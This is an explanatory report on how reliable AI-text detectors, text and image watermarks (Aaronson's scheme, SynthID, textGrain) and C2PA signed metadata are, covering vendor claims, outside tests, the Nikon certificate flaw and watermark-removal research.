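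Edited text causes a different problem because people disagree about the right answer. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only once the editing passes a certain level, whereas some benchmarks count any text that has passed through a language model, even if it changed only 2% of the words. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested a case with a clear rule, since some scientific conferences let peer reviewers use AI to polish their writing but not to write the review. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and produced versions with different amounts of AI involvement, totaling about 50,000 reviews.

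Pangram detected 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews, and GPTZero detected 95.8%. Pangram flagged no untouched human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. Both tools have a "mixed" label, but Pangram applied its "AI" label to 3.1% of the human reviews that AI had only polished, and GPTZero did so for 3.4%. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI only for permitted polishing, an error rate of 3% would have meant 2,250 false accusations.

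The share of edited text that detectors flag also varies widely between studies. GPTZero flagged 3.4% of the polished reviews, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that it flagged 38% to 49% of the polished abstracts. A university that permits AI proofreading would need to test a detector on the kind of writing its own students do before relying on either figure.

Detectors may be less likely to falsely flag whole papers than short reviews. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to one of its tracks, 18.4% of the total, after Pangram flagged a large share of the text in each. Saha and colleagues point out that a polished paper would need many separate false flags to have that much text flagged, which is improbable if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because a style that triggers one false flag could trigger others throughout the paper.

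Test results conflict most on AI text that has been deliberately disguised. Jabarian and Imas put AI passages through a commercial tool meant to make them look human. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In the peer-review test, Pangram labelled 93% of disguised AI reviews "AI" or "mixed" and GPTZero 87%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, however, reported that both missed more than 96% of disguised abstracts. The studies used different disguising methods and different kinds of text, so a good score against one method is little evidence of how a detector will do against another.

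Adding a second detector doesn't solve the problem of disguised text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that the correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores for recent abstracts fell from 0.74 to 0.19 after the abstracts were disguised. Asking a model to imitate a particular author also helped AI text pass as human. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of such passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones.

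A new AI model can make a detector outdated. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 human-written abstracts. They trained their own detectors on each company's older models, set the threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts, and then tested them on the next model. The detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new models, but 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

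Retraining on the new model's output restores detection, but covering every model at once involves a trade-off between false flags and missed AI text. The researchers ran 23 specialised detectors together and counted a text as AI-written if any of them flagged it, which wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

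The same study found a similar pattern with Pangram, which flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Authors are less likely to be harmed by this kind of error, since an outdated detector of this kind misses AI text but rarely flags human writing. For a journal that screens submissions with it, a low rate of flags might mean only that authors have switched to a newer model.

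### Claims and results

The table compares vendors' claims with outside results. Each date is when the test was done or published, except for Workado's, which is the date of the FTC's complaint.

| Claim | Claimant | Test set | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.3% accurate | Workado | Non-academic text, tested by the model's student developers | Caught 53.2% of AI text; 74.5% overall accuracy at best | 2025 |
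| At least 99% accurate | Many developers | Over 6 million AI texts (Dugan and colleagues) | Disguised text and unfamiliar models easily fooled the 12 detectors tested | 2024 |
| False positive rate under 1% | Turnitin | 81 human, AI and mixed essays (Atamhenwan) | Flagged no human essays; misjudged the AI share of mixed ones | June 2026 |
| False positive rate under 1% | GPTZero | 495 human and 594 AI passages (Epoch AI) | Flagged no human passages; missed 1% of plain AI text and 11% of style imitations | June 2026 |
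| False positive rate pushed "toward zero" | Pangram | 1,992 human passages and AI counterparts (Jabarian and Imas) | Flagged no human passages at a threshold of 0.5; missed 1.3–2.7% of AI text | August 2025 |
| As above | Pangram | 5,000 human abstracts and rewrites by 23 models (Nakajima and Mizuno) | Flagged one human abstract; missed most rewrites by Muse-Glimmer | October 2026 |

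## Why were text watermarks held back until 2026?

Detectors such as Pangram can miss text from new AI models. A text watermark avoids this problem because the model's developer deliberately adds a pattern to the text. OpenAI had a working prototype in November 2022 but didn't release a text watermark until October 2026.

Google was already watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot by October 2024. OpenAI gave technical and ethical reasons for holding back, while critics suspected it feared losing users. Most of the technical problems remained in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI introduced watermarks to comply with a new EU law.

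### How the model picks a watermarked word

Scott Aaronson, who later co-wrote the launch announcement for OpenAI's classifier, designed the watermark in 2022 while spending a year at the company. He described the general idea that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and discussed the formula in his 2023 interview with AXRP.

OpenAI's models chose among about 100,000 tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and OpenAI's server then normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the draw:

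1. For each candidate token i, the server feeds a secret key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate itself into a pseudorandom function. The function returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same number.
2. The server computes rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) for each candidate, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave it.
3. The server picks the candidate with the largest result.

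Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3. If the function returns 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey", the results are 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so the server picks "grey". With different preceding words, the function would return different numbers, and the server would pick "overcast" seven times out of ten.

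The exponent 1/pᵢ ensures that candidate i is chosen with probability pᵢ, just as it would be without the watermark. If rᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random, on average pᵢ times an hour. The candidate with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) corresponds to the bus with the shortest wait. When several such buses run independently, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the candidates' probabilities, which add up to 1, so candidate i wins with probability pᵢ.

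### How the detector scores a text

To check a text, someone with the key recomputes r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r) to get a score. An r of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, and an r of 0.99 adds 4.6. The check requires neither the language model nor the user's prompt.

If the writer didn't use the key, each r is just a random number between 0 and 1. The quantity −ln(1 − r) then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the total for n tokens averages n, with a standard deviation of √n. For 400 tokens, or about 300 words, the average is 400 and the standard deviation is 20. A score of 500 is five standard deviations above average and arises by chance about twice in a million. (A normal bell curve would put it at about three in ten million, but this distribution has a longer upper tail.)

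Watermarked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens with a high r. If the model has k equally likely tokens to choose from, the chosen one adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k to the score on average:

| Equally likely next tokens | Average score per token | Average total for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 400 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 600 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 833 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1,172 |

When the model has only one possible token, the average is the same as for unmarked text, so the watermark leaves no trace. A 400-token text would average 500 if the model had two equally good options for half the tokens and only one for the rest.

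Longer texts are easier to classify because the extra score grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. For the same mixture of choices, the average score would be 2.5 standard deviations above unmarked text at 100 tokens, 5 at 400 tokens and 10 at 1,600 tokens. Aaronson said in his lecture that a few hundred tokens were enough to get a reasonable signal from the prototype, which the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built.

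OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the records for a match. Aaronson objected that answering such searches could reveal how other people had used the model. A match also proves little if the text is very predictable, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

### Why editing weakens the signal

Each r depends on several neighbouring tokens, so changing one token spoils its score and those of the next few. If the function uses the four preceding tokens, a token keeps its r only when it and those four are unchanged. Replacing 5% of the tokens at random would then leave about 77% of the signal (0.95⁵), and replacing 25% would leave about 24% (0.75⁵).

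In the 400-token example, replacing a quarter of the tokens lowers the average score from 500 to about 424. A detector with a threshold of about 448 would have a false positive rate of 1%. It would catch almost all of the original texts but only about one in eight of the edited ones.

Aaronson likewise told his audience in 2022 that he expected the signal to survive if someone inserted or deleted a few words, but not if another AI paraphrased the whole text. *PostMark* (2024) cites three earlier papers for the finding that most watermarks become less effective after paraphrasing, translation or cropping. It proposes a watermark that adds words to finished text, and it reports relatively high detection rates even after paraphrasing.

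### How Google's watermark differs

Google DeepMind announced its text watermark in May 2024, in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) gave the details in *Nature* that October. The method, SynthID-Text, also derives its randomness from a key and the preceding tokens, but it replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament.

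In a three-round version, the server first draws eight candidate words according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. It pairs them at random, and a function that depends on the key gives each word a 0 or a 1. The word with the higher number in each pair advances, and the server breaks ties at random. The server then compares the four winners in pairs using new numbers, and the winner of a third round between the last two becomes the next word.

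When two different words compete, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time for a word chosen without the key. The detector averages these numbers over all words and rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text. Extra rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before because every round leaves less choice for the next. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds.

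With two words in each match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, as Aaronson's rule does. The other main family of watermarks does not preserve them. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed choosing a random set of "green" tokens before each word and making the model somewhat more likely to use them. The developer can strengthen such a watermark by favouring green tokens more heavily, but this somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

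The *Nature* paper measured three things:

- **Quality.** Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over about 20 million responses. The rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference.
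- **Detection.** At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text caught more watermarked text than an Aaronson-type scheme did on passages of the same length. The advantage was largest when the model had little freedom in choosing words, and small when it had a lot.
- **Speed.** The watermark slowed a small Google model by 0.57%.

The 20 million responses are good evidence that users didn't notice the watermark, but that experiment didn't test detection. The researchers tested detection on much smaller models, using prompts from a public set of questions. They acknowledged that edits and paraphrasing weaken the signal and that other people could forge it. A watermark also can't identify text from developers who don't use one, and watermarks are hard to enforce on models that anyone can download and run.

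### Why OpenAI didn't release its watermark

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he hoped OpenAI could roll out the watermark "with future GPT releases". OpenAI rolled it out in October 2026.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detection tool had been ready for about a year, but that the company was divided over releasing them. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* described the decision as a choice between acting responsibly and protecting the company's profits. The Journal also reported that, in an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it included watermarks.

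OpenAI gave its reasons in a 4 August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put audio and images first because it considered them riskier. It described the text watermark as "highly accurate" and effective even against some paraphrasing, but raised three problems.

The first reason was that the watermark could be removed. Rewording a whole text with another AI model weakened it so much that OpenAI considered it trivial for bad actors to get around. This seriously limits its use against organised propaganda, but matters less for detecting text that people paste in unchanged, as a careless student might with ChatGPT. Google's watermark and the classifier OpenAI released in 2023 had the same weakness.

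OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. This differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found in commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged essays that non-native speakers had written themselves. A watermark detector shouldn't wrongly flag one group more often than another, because how people write doesn't depend on the watermark's key. But it would correctly reveal that someone had used AI. A teacher or employer might hold that against them even if the use was legitimate, and a more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this.

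The third problem was the total number of false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that screened 100 million human-written documents of 400 tokens each would wrongly flag a million of them. With a threshold of 500 in Aaronson's scheme, it would wrongly flag about 200. But watermarked texts in the earlier example scored 500 on average, so the stricter threshold would miss about half of them.

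As an alternative, OpenAI was studying signed metadata for text, which it said would produce no false positives. It was too early to tell how well this would work. But a signature attached to a file is lost when someone copies the words into an email.

### Was the real reason commercial?

OpenAI's three problems were real but don't fully explain its decision to hold back the watermark. It had released its 2023 classifier despite poor test scores, and by its own account the watermark was far more accurate. Google had similar technical information and went ahead with one.

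The survey shows that OpenAI had looked into the effect on its business. A company that adopts a watermark alone risks losing users who don't want others to detect their AI use, since they can switch to a competitor. This would have given OpenAI a commercial reason to wait even if it also believed its ethical arguments. *OpenAI delays ChatGPT watermarking system amid internal disagreements* quotes a statement to TechCrunch in which a spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but repeated the concerns about circumvention and non-English speakers. The quoted text didn't mention a possible loss of users.

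OpenAI introduced a text watermark in 2026, when EU law required it, and switched it on by default only for users in the EU. It still described text watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations". If technical weakness had been the decisive reason for the delay, OpenAI would have waited for a much more robust watermark, so legal pressure probably mattered more than technical progress. The choice of region doesn't show whether OpenAI was protecting its revenue or its users, because either aim would be a reason to do no more than the law required.

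A rule that covers every provider also reduces the commercial risk of watermarking, because users who wanted unmarked text would have fewer major chatbots to switch to. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI generated text*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all agreed to the EU's rules by August 2026.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. The company applied it worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. The watermark began with new models, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support it, including several released before the law took effect. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable under some non-default settings.

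Anthropic claims that the watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers and contains nothing that could identify a user. To support the claim about quality, it cites internal testing, without figures, and Google's experiments with Gemini. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations includes a detection rate or a false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how long a passage must be for a result to be reliable.

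Some critics objected that the watermark covers too much. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) noted that many people were upset, though Google already seemed to be doing something similar. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) pointed out that the watermark could flag text Claude had only proofread, which the EU law exempts.

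The mathematics suggests this is unlikely for light proofreading. When Claude copies a person's sentence, it has almost no choice about the next word, so those words carry no signal. If it had two equally good options for only 20 words in a 400-token text, the average score in Aaronson's scheme would rise from 400 to 410, or half a standard deviation. Anthropic also expects that a few corrections may be too little to detect.

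The objection is stronger for translation and heavy editing. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so someone who wrote an article in Polish and had Claude translate it into English would get a fully watermarked text. The detector can't distinguish this from an article Claude wrote from scratch. The watermark would expose the kind of user OpenAI had worried about in 2024.

Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. It says one could argue about whether text rewritten that thoroughly is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but if another AI did it, the text is still AI-generated and no longer carries Claude's mark.

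### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI told ChatGPT users in August 2026 that it planned to extend its provenance signals, and on 5 October it announced a text watermark called textGrain. OpenAI would begin using it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

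OpenAI published more about performance than Anthropic did. Besides the results for psychology passages, it reported that detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where there is less freedom in choosing words. Rijo reported that the detection rate was only 17% after a quarter of the words in a passage had changed. This is close to the one in eight calculated for Aaronson's scheme, although textGrain may work differently and OpenAI's passages differed from the invented example.

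OpenAI also claimed that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it had tested, including SynthID-Text. Rijo noted that OpenAI's documents contained no figures for this comparison. OpenAI planned to open-source the technology and add details to its technical report, which would let other researchers check the claim.

The table compares the two watermarks.

| | Claude's watermark | OpenAI's textGrain |
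|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide, on supported models | EU users of ChatGPT and Codex; business customers anywhere who switch it on |
| Detection rate on unedited text | Not given in Anthropic's explanations | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 (psychology, 1% false positive target) |
| Detection rate after editing | Not given | 17% after a quarter of the words change |
| Who can use the detector | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, the media, researchers and schools, and some businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

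OpenAI's regional approach also makes a negative result less informative. Someone checking an English text usually doesn't know which country its writer was in, and ChatGPT text from the United States normally has no watermark, so even a perfect watermark detector wouldn't identify it. Positive results become less reliable too, because a larger share of them are false when few of the texts being checked are watermarked.

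### Who can check the claims?

No independent tests of either company's detector appear to have been published. Outside researchers can study the published methods and run them on open models, as the work on paraphrasing did, but they need each company's permission to measure the error rates of its deployed system.

Outsiders have also questioned whether watermarking has side effects. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reported research suggesting that it could change how a model behaves and make it less secure. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Google's results. The guarantee that a watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged holds on average over many possible keys, but a watermark with one fixed key can still favour a particular answer to a particular prompt. Ratings of ordinary Gemini conversations would probably not reveal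 a change that affected only rare, dangerous requests.

OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", according to Rijo. This is consistent with what the company learned from its classifier, which teachers could use on individual students without any training. Restricting access also makes it harder for people to check whether their edits have removed a watermark. By contrast, anyone can use the image-checking tool that OpenAI introduced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

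Most readers get no benefit from the watermark. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, complained that providers could comply with the law through detectors that most people cannot access. The EU's grace period for older AI systems ended on 2 December 2026. That day, Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quoted Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

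## How reliable are the tools that trace where an image came from?

Unlike text watermarks, image watermarks come with tools that anyone can use to detect them. OpenAI and Google released such tools in 2026, about three years after promising the White House that they would mark AI-made images and audio.

### What the companies promised in 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). One commitment was to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images through "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made similar commitments that September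 (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023).

A White House official acknowledged that there was still "technical work to be done", The Star reported in *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023). In the same article, James Steyer, who runs the ratings organisation Common Sense Media, praised the policy but warned that many tech companies had not lived up to voluntary pledges.

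Google was watermarking its AI-generated images well before it let the public check for the watermark. It announced the watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. According to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google was marking all its AI-generated images by October 2025, but only trusted testers could use the detector. Google opened a public version on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). By then, according to Google, more than 180 billion pieces of content carried the mark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

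OpenAI began attaching signed metadata to its images in early 2024, but added an invisible watermark, Google's SynthID, only in May 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Nvidia also uses SynthID and that support for Apple's models is due "soon".

Other signatories had offered the public less. Meta and Microsoft had published watermarking models that anyone could use, but Gowal and colleagues noted in October 2025 that Meta still had no public tool for checking images. Adobe adds signed metadata through its Creative Cloud software.

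### OpenAI's image classifier

In May 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to test a classifier that estimated whether an image came from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. In OpenAI's own tests, an early version caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of non-AI images. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation made little difference, but some other edits lowered its accuracy.

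The classifier also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators as OpenAI's. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, of which 50 came from DALL·E 3, 150 from other AI generators and 800 from cameras. At the rates OpenAI reported, the classifier would flag 49 DALL·E 3 images, 8 to 15 other AI images and up to 4 photographs. Nearly all the flagged pictures would be AI-generated, but 14% to 28% of them would not have come from DALL·E 3. The classifier would also miss about 140 of the 200 AI images, because it was designed to detect only OpenAI's.

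OpenAI doesn't appear to have opened the classifier to the public or published later figures for it. Gowal and colleagues, who work for a competitor, thought it seemed "rather fragile" when images were edited in certain ways.

The verification tool that OpenAI introduced on 19 May 2026 draws on lessons from the classifier, but it looks for signed C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark from OpenAI instead of judging the picture's appearance. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict, because an OpenAI image can lose both. In July OpenAI extended the tool to audio and let developers build it into their own products.

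Checking for OpenAI's signature or watermark should greatly reduce confusion between generators, because other companies' images don't normally carry either. But the tool can't recognise an OpenAI image that has lost both, whereas a classifier might.

Classifiers are still useful, especially for images from freely downloadable models, whose users can leave out any mark. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculated that the company's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on images from known generators when nobody was trying to fool them. But they also cited results in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test sets, and deliberate attacks cut some detectors' detection rates to below 30%.

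### How C2PA signs a picture

Signed metadata doesn't require software to guess where a picture came from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or AI generator records the picture's origin when it creates the file:

1. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. It writes the hash into a record called a manifest, together with statements such as which device took the picture, what edits followed and whether AI was involved.
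3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. It attaches a certificate, which links the public key to the signer. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for signers, issues the certificate.

To check a picture, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature and, because anyone can create a key and sign a file with it, confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The blogger Sean Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the list when he wrote about C2PA.

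A screenshot removes the manifest, the record of where an image came from, because it copies only the pixels into a new file. Attaching the old manifest to the new file wouldn't help, since the hashes wouldn't match. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading a picture to a website also strip the manifest. A missing manifest is therefore normal and is weak evidence of whether a picture is genuine.

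A valid manifest proves that a particular signer signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed since. It doesn't prove that the signer's statements are true, as Nikon's camera showed.

### The Nikon suspension

Nikon launched its Authenticity Service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Users could load a certificate onto the camera, which then signed their pictures. Nikon said this would let them "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera" and, with compatible editing software, that nobody had made misleading edits.

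Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign an image that it had not taken. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Over the following weeks, Horshack also got the camera to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* pointed out that he hadn't needed to break the encryption.

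Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service and told users that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid proof of provenance, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Early customers therefore lost that proof for their genuine photographs too.

Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could" to deal with the flaw quickly. But a permanent fix would probably require new camera software, and Nikon gave no date for it. On 25 August 2026, almost a year after the launch, the service was "still disabled", according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

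### Why some checkers accepted the false images

Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until they next connected to Nikon's cloud service.

Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem either, because a checker has to look up whether a certificate is still valid, and the standard C2PA software didn't do this by default. When Horshack switched the lookup on, his false images failed the check. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the lookup automatic.

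*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, reports that the problem remained in April 2026. Adobe's checker still labeled the signature on Horshack's AI image valid, while another approved checker labeled it invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

To protect privacy, C2PA made it optional to ask a certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked, since asking about one certificate can reveal whose pictures someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a public list of revoked certificates, which C2PA's rules forbid, would protect privacy better because people could download the whole list without revealing which entry they needed.

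There is also a good reason not to reject every signature whose certificate has lapsed, since a genuine photograph is still genuine after its certificate expires. C2PA says checkers can validate manifests indefinitely, even after the certificate expires or is revoked. This rule is much harder to defend when a company revokes certificates because its cameras signed false images. It also hasn't worked reliably for genuine files. Golaszewski and colleagues found that a picture from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed.

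In the same analysis, the researchers changed the recorded time on one signed picture and the location on another, and checkers displayed the false information without a warning. They also found that C2PA's certification programme relied largely on companies' own statements that their products followed the rules. They concluded that people shouldn't yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, financial disclosures or journalism, which was one of the main uses Nikon had in mind.

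One of the researchers, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent critic of C2PA. Goedecke considers the system fairly robust apart from physical attacks on cameras. Young and colleagues at Microsoft largely agree with the critics about cameras, even though the company co-founded C2PA. They concluded that an ordinary offline camera can't establish an image's origin with high confidence, because the owner controls the device and may be able to interfere with what it signs. They recommend that manufacturers protect the signing process with secure hardware.

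Other manufacturers have carried on. Canon (2026) began offering a C2PA system to news organisations in May 2026, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also checks that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a screen. Apple announced a system for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The system signs the data at the camera sensor and relies on Apple's signature, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Developers quickly asked what such a signature would prove if someone photographed a screen.

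### Google's claims for SynthID

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to a finished image and another to detect them. It works on images from any generator, so OpenAI could adopt it.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common edits, such as rotation, compression, filters and added text, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting in each range. The table compares the results with those of WAM, an open-source watermark from Meta that had the highest overall detection rate among the other methods. Both columns show the share of marked images detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

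| Edit | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 edits, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 edits, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combined edits only, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID-O's results are excellent for everyday use, and human raters noticed fewer flaws in images marked with it than with any other method tested. But if only 1% of the images someone checked carried the watermark, about one in eleven positive results would be wrong.

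Google ran this static test on its own product. The test measured how well the watermark survives ordinary edits, not whether someone could remove it on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that perfect security is impossible, and their goal was to make attacks by outsiders "computationally infeasible at scale".

### What outsiders found

An outside test in August 2026 cast doubt on that goal. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a general watermark-removal method on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator. When Gemini was then used to check for SynthID, it no longer detected the watermark in any of them. The images still looked good, and a faster version of the method took half a second per image.

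With only 20 images tested, the true survival rate could be as high as about 14%. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Google's goal. The researchers hadn't tailored their method to SynthID and didn't use its detector to guide the removal. An attacker who could do both would have a better chance than they did.

SynthID was not unusually weak. After the attack was used on nine other watermarking methods, checkers read 53% of the hidden bits correctly on average, only slightly better than guessing. Young and colleagues also cite 2025 research that removed image watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

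Some watermarks disappear even when nobody is trying to remove them. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that ordinary AI editing, such as asking a model to change part of a picture, damages watermarks that survive cropping and compression. Google's 30 edits did not include this kind. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) sets out a fuller test, with eight watermarking methods and five AI editors at four strengths. Such tests will matter more as AI editing becomes standard in phones and photo software.

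Whether SynthID is "robust", as the 2023 commitment required, depends on who is using the image. It should reliably identify a Google image that someone has cropped and reposted, but it is much less dependable when a propagandist wants to hide where an image came from.

A weak watermark is also harder to withdraw than a certificate. Nikon could revoke its certificates, at least in principle, but Google can't change the watermarks in billions of pictures that people have already shared. Google can improve the detector, but as Gowal and colleagues note, it has to keep supporting old versions of the watermark, and new systems may have the same weaknesses as the old ones.

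As with text watermarks, a public detector also lets attackers check whether they have removed the watermark. Young and colleagues recommended extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies make their detectors public. OpenAI and Google accepted some of this risk for images.

### Do the marks create false confidence?

In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) argues that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. For example, few people would have taken Horshack's pug for a photograph without its signature, but checking the signature gave them a reason to.

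Better accuracy doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. A newsroom that has seen a tool give 999 right answers may not question the next one.

These tools can also lead people to distrust real photographs. If someone uses AI to remove a speck of dust from a photograph, the edited file may carry an AI watermark. A simple checker might then label the whole picture as AI-generated, and a politician could use that label to dismiss real evidence. Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original.

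Supporters of these tools reply that several signals together are more reliable than one. A manifest can describe a picture's history in detail but is easy to lose. A watermark is more durable, and although it carries less information, it can include a reference number that leads a checker to a stored copy of the manifest. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), the two are most useful when they reinforce each other in this way. If they disagree, a reviewer has a specific reason to investigate.

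Young and colleagues considered a system that checks an image's manifest, watermark and fingerprint (a code used to search a database for similar images). They listed 60 possible combinations of results from the three checks, 20 of which gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file had a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

The share of pictures that would pass could differ from a third, because some combinations are more common than others. The researchers expected most files to have no usable signal until more companies adopt C2PA. Their standard for high confidence is also strict. A screenshot might keep its watermark, but its hash would no longer match, so the system couldn't confirm that it was an exact copy of the original.

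Many users don't need an exact match. Someone who only wants to know whether OpenAI's software made a picture can learn a lot from a watermark alone, even on a resized copy. But a court checking whether anyone has altered a file needs the matching hash. Young and colleagues would show the public only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from weaker ones. OpenAI's tool reports metadata and watermarks separately, so users can see which kind of evidence they have.

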